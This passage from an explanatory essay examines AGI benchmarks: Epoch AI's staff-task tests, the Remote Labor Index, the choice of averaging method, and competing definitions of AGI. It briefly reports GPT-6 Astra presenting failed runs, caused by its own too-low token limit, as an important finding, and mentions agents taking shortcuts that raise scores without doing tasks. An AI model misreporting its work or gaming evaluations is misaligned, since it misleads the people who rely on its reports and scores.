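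The results also show that a long METR time horizon on software tasks is weak evidence about freelance work in general. The agents' success rate didn't fall on projects that had taken professionals longer. The agents couldn't transcribe music, which is quick for a skilled person, but they took minutes to finish some digital art and programming projects that would take a person hours.

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, tested six models on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and the design of research projects. Each model got a workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new employee would get. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help.

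Epoch judged the results by the standards it applies to its employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. The models did better on well-defined work such as programming and data analysis than on tasks that needed judgement. For example, Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphic style and still produced a chart too crowded to read easily. In November, Epoch tested six models again, this time including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None met the employee standard, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

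An AI that scores 65% may be able to take over much less than 65% of the work. A model that completed 65 out of 100 tasks perfectly and failed the other 35 would automate 65 tasks. A model that met 65% of the requirements on every task would get the same score but automate none of them. Epoch's results are closer to the second case, because a person would still have had to find and fix the mistakes.

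The score also leaves out work that AI has already taken over. Epoch removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps dropping tasks that models can do, the average could stay well below 100% while AI does more and more of the organization's work.

In both tests, agents were bad at judging their own work. The Center for AI Safety found that they tended to be too optimistic and that adding the critic improved the results. In one of Epoch's tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs gave no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. In DeepMind's terms, this is a weakness in metacognition, an ability for which DeepMind says there are few good tests. Hendrycks and colleagues don't list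 metacognition as a separate ability.

### How the averaging decides the verdict

How evaluators combine the scores can matter more than the scores themselves. Suppose a system scores 100% on nine abilities and 0% on a tenth. Its average (arithmetic mean) is 90%, which sounds close to AGI, but its geometric mean (the tenth root of the scores' product) and its lowest score are both 0%.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an ordinary average lets strength in one ability make up for complete failure in another. He considers a family of averages with an adjustable exponent, p:

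M(p) = ( (s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) ÷ n )^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores for the n abilities. When p is 1, the result is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more. When p is a very large negative number, the result is close to the lowest of the n scores.

| Profile | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Lowest score |
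|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine at 100%, one at 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Nine at 100%, one at 1% | 90.1% | 63.1% | 9.2% | 1% |
| Nine at 100%, one at 10% | 91% | 79.4% | 52.6% | 10% |
| All ten at 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The arithmetic mean ranks the system with one ability missing far above the one that scores 60% on everything, but the other three measures rank it far below.

Fourati's own measure is the average of M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. It lowers GPT-4 from 27% to 7% and GPT-5 from 58% to 24%. (He starts from a total for GPT-5 that is one point higher than in the table above.)

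This measure exposes a missing ability that an ordinary average hides, but the result depends heavily on the number that replaces a zero. Fourati uses about a millionth of the full score, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16% instead of 0%. A minimum of 1% would give about 39%, and a billionth would give about 8%, although no memory test could distinguish a millionth from a billionth. The measure can also exaggerate progress. If GPT-5's memory storage score rose from 0% to 30%, its ordinary average would rise by only three points, but its geometric mean would jump from 16% to about 55%.

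Fourati also argues that 24% is more realistic than 58% because versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, the foundation's earlier grid puzzles. But percentages from different tests don't measure the same thing. By Fourati's reasoning, GPT-5's 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index would show that 24% is also far too high.

The choice of average should depend on how many abilities a job needs at once. If each job needs one of the ten abilities, chosen at random, the system with nine perfect abilities and one missing can do 90% of jobs. If each job needs three, it can do 70%, because three in ten jobs will need the missing ability. If every job needs all ten, it can't do any. The ordinary average is therefore right for jobs that need one ability, and the lowest score is right for jobs that need all ten. Most real work is somewhere in between. This may partly explain why GPT-5 scored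 57% on separate abilities but almost nothing on freelance projects that combine several.

Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They warn that a system that scored 90% in total but had no memory storage would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the whole profile as well as the total. They also say their equal weights are one reasonable choice among many.

### Problems with the yardsticks

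Tests tend to favour tasks that are easy to grade. A program can check a mathematical answer in a moment, but someone has to open a 3D model to judge its quality. The Center for AI Safety tried to avoid this work by building an AI judge and adjusting it to match people's verdicts on four earlier systems. The judge passed far too many projects by newer models. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while human evaluators passed 6.3% and 8.3%. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it could help track progress but not measure how good the work was. The judge had to operate the same professional software as the agents, and was probably bad at it for the same reasons.

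Even tests of economic value usually use well-defined tasks, which Epoch AI concluded in February 2026 were too self-contained to show whether AI could automate whole jobs. The choice of fields is also disputed. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) argues that tests should focus on the fields where advanced AI will matter most, rather than follow each field's share of the economy. Its benchmark covers chip design and quantitative trading but leaves out government and real estate. That makes sense for comparing expensive models, but a test of generality must also include fields where AI is less useful.

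Developers can also train a model on questions like those in the test. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rewording the questions or using similar new ones, which their method allows because it specifies kinds of task rather than a fixed set of questions. Two evaluators could then give the same model different scores. Epoch checked for prior knowledge by having models play both Slay the Spire, a video game that is nearly ten years old, and its 2026 sequel. At the hardest setting, GPT-6 Astra won 17% of runs in the original and 35% in the sequel. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, so the scores can't be compared directly, but Astra's results didn't depend only on what people had written about the old game. Agents may also find a shortcut that raises their score without doing the task, and Lassiter and Bent report that current evaluations seldom detect this.

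The choice of human baseline also changes the result. Astra wins 98% of runs at the basic setting but is far behind top players, who win an estimated 85% of runs at the original game's hardest setting. DeepMind would use adults who have finished secondary school as the baseline. Hendrycks and colleagues give 100% only to someone who has mastered every ability on their list, which many university graduates haven't. The Remote Labor Index compares each piece of work with a specialist's, and hardly anyone could design the ring, animate an advertisement and draw the floor plan to a professional standard.

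A second professional wouldn't score 100% on the index either. If the two professionals were equally good and the evaluators never declared a tie, the second would win only half the time. Ties count as successes, so the second professional's score would probably be above 50%. That score is unknown, but it is the right comparison for Fable 5.2's 41.3%, so the remaining gap is smaller than the distance to 100%.

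Differences in cost also complicate comparisons. The Center for AI Safety let most models spend up to $50 per project but gave Fable 5 a limit of $150 because its tokens cost more. These limits let most projects finish, but the models weren't compared at equal cost. A fair comparison with people is even harder, because the human cost depends on what is counted. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game, but it estimates that the energy their brains used on each game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity, about 19,000 times less.

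None of these scales has equal units. A rise from 27% to 57% need not be the same amount of progress as a rise from 57% to 87%. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics in 2025, so Claude's help in proving the Riemann hypothesis, which Understanding AI reported in November 2026, would earn no extra points. Percentiles are uneven too. If an ability follows a bell curve, moving from the 98th percentile to the 99th takes about as much improvement as moving from the 50th to the 60th.

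Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many tests into one scale, but the overall score hides uneven ability. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 166 overall, 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. By late October, Astra's overall score had risen to 169, presumably because Epoch had added more results. The two models at the top of the index in November failed to meet Epoch's employee standard, so a high ranking doesn't guarantee acceptable work.

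### Does a missing ability rule out general agency?

Much of the dispute about whether AI systems are already general comes down to a short argument:

1. A general agent needs every ability on the list.
2. Current systems lack at least one of them.
3. So current systems aren't general agents.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The usual candidate for the missing ability is lasting learning.

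The first premise is too strong, because people's abilities are uneven too. A deaf person would lose most of the points for auditory processing but can still pursue many kinds of goals in unfamiliar situations, because they have other ways to get the information they need.

Memory is harder to replace. Henry Molaison lost the ability to form most kinds of lasting memory after brain surgery in 1953. He could still reason and hold a conversation, but he needed care for the rest of his life. His case suggests that someone without lasting memory can be a capable agent for a few minutes at a time but can't manage a life or a job alone. Some abilities therefore matter more than others, and how much they matter depends on how long the agent has to work without help.

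The second premise depends on what counts as lacking an ability. Stored notes sometimes help agents with later tasks, but practice alone seems to help much less. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reports little sign that models learned from experience when they played a complex board game repeatedly.

The argument can also use "ability" in two different senses. The first premise is most convincing if any way of learning from experience counts, including keeping a notebook, while the second is most convincing if only changes inside the model count. Accepting both premises in these different senses doesn't show that current systems aren't general agents. The argument would also have to show either that a system can't learn adequately from experience by keeping notes or that a general agent must learn without them.

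Hendrycks and colleagues call it a "capability contortion" when a system uses a strength to cover for a weakness, such as a huge context window in place of lasting memory, or web searches in place of reliable recall. They argue that these substitutes are inefficient and fail on work that takes days or weeks of accumulated context. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, objects that people also rely on notebooks, calculators and one another, so it isn't obvious why an AI system should have to do without its tools.

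Burnell and colleagues propose testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose the parts and it may be impossible to separate them. They acknowledge the awkward result that a model seems to become more intelligent when someone builds better software around it. Tools can also defeat the purpose of a test, since a history quiz no longer measures a system's memory if the system can search the web.

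Tests of real work avoid much of this problem because clients judge the finished work, whether or not the designer used a notebook. On the Remote Labor Index, agents had professional software and plenty of time, but even the best failed 58.7% of the projects. Tools therefore don't yet make up for all of the agents' weaknesses. The results also suggest that generality is a matter of degree, since a system that matches specialists on 41.3% of such varied projects is far more general than one that matches them on 2.5%.

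### Has AGI arrived?

Bauschard reports that at the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it reasonable to believe that the AGI era had begun, and closed his remarks with "Welcome to the AGI era." The newsletter Latent Space summarized this as a stronger claim, that AGI was here. No test available today could refute Brockman's historical claim that people may one day see Astra as the start of a new period.

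OpenAI's charter has a more testable definition, which is highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Astra falls well short of that on the Remote Labor Index, where its work matched or beat the professional's on about 21% of freelance projects. Such projects are only part of the economy, but a system that outperformed people at most work should do better on them.

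Astra scored 99.9% on the ARC Prize Foundation's unfamiliar games. The foundation called it a "step-function change" in what leading models can do, but declined to call it AGI. The games test only part of what the foundation's definition of AGI requires, and it had said before any model came close to a perfect score that such a score wouldn't prove AGI.

Ethan Mollick, a professor who studies entrepreneurship, defines AGI more narrowly, as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do on a computer. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) concludes that Claude Fable 5.2 is "almost" AGI, or what he calls "Jagged AGI", because it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. His definition excludes most whole jobs because using a computer is only one part of them. His conclusion is therefore compatible with Epoch's finding that no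 model met its employee standard.

Mollick's examples show both the strengths and the gaps. From a single request, Fable 5.2 worked out how to control a small keyboard with light-up keys, apparently without any public instructions, and wrote six games for it. Asked to start a business, it considered 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment sellers which parks and water projects local governments were planning. It read public agendas from 201 local governments to produce the first issues. Mollick would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had come up with this plan, but he stopped the project before finding out whether the model could run the business.

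Fable 5.2 did less well when Mollick asked it to turn a famously demanding 1941 literature course by the poet W. H. Auden into something fun. The research was good, and Mollick found no major errors in the finished site. But the first version was a dull course website with tests, and the next was a childish game about ringing bells. The model fixed each problem within minutes of being told about it but hadn't noticed any of them on its own. Mollick isn't sure whether this was poor taste, a weakness in the AI or his own failure to explain what he wanted. But he had asked for something fun, and a good human designer would probably have seen that a website full of tests didn't meet that request.
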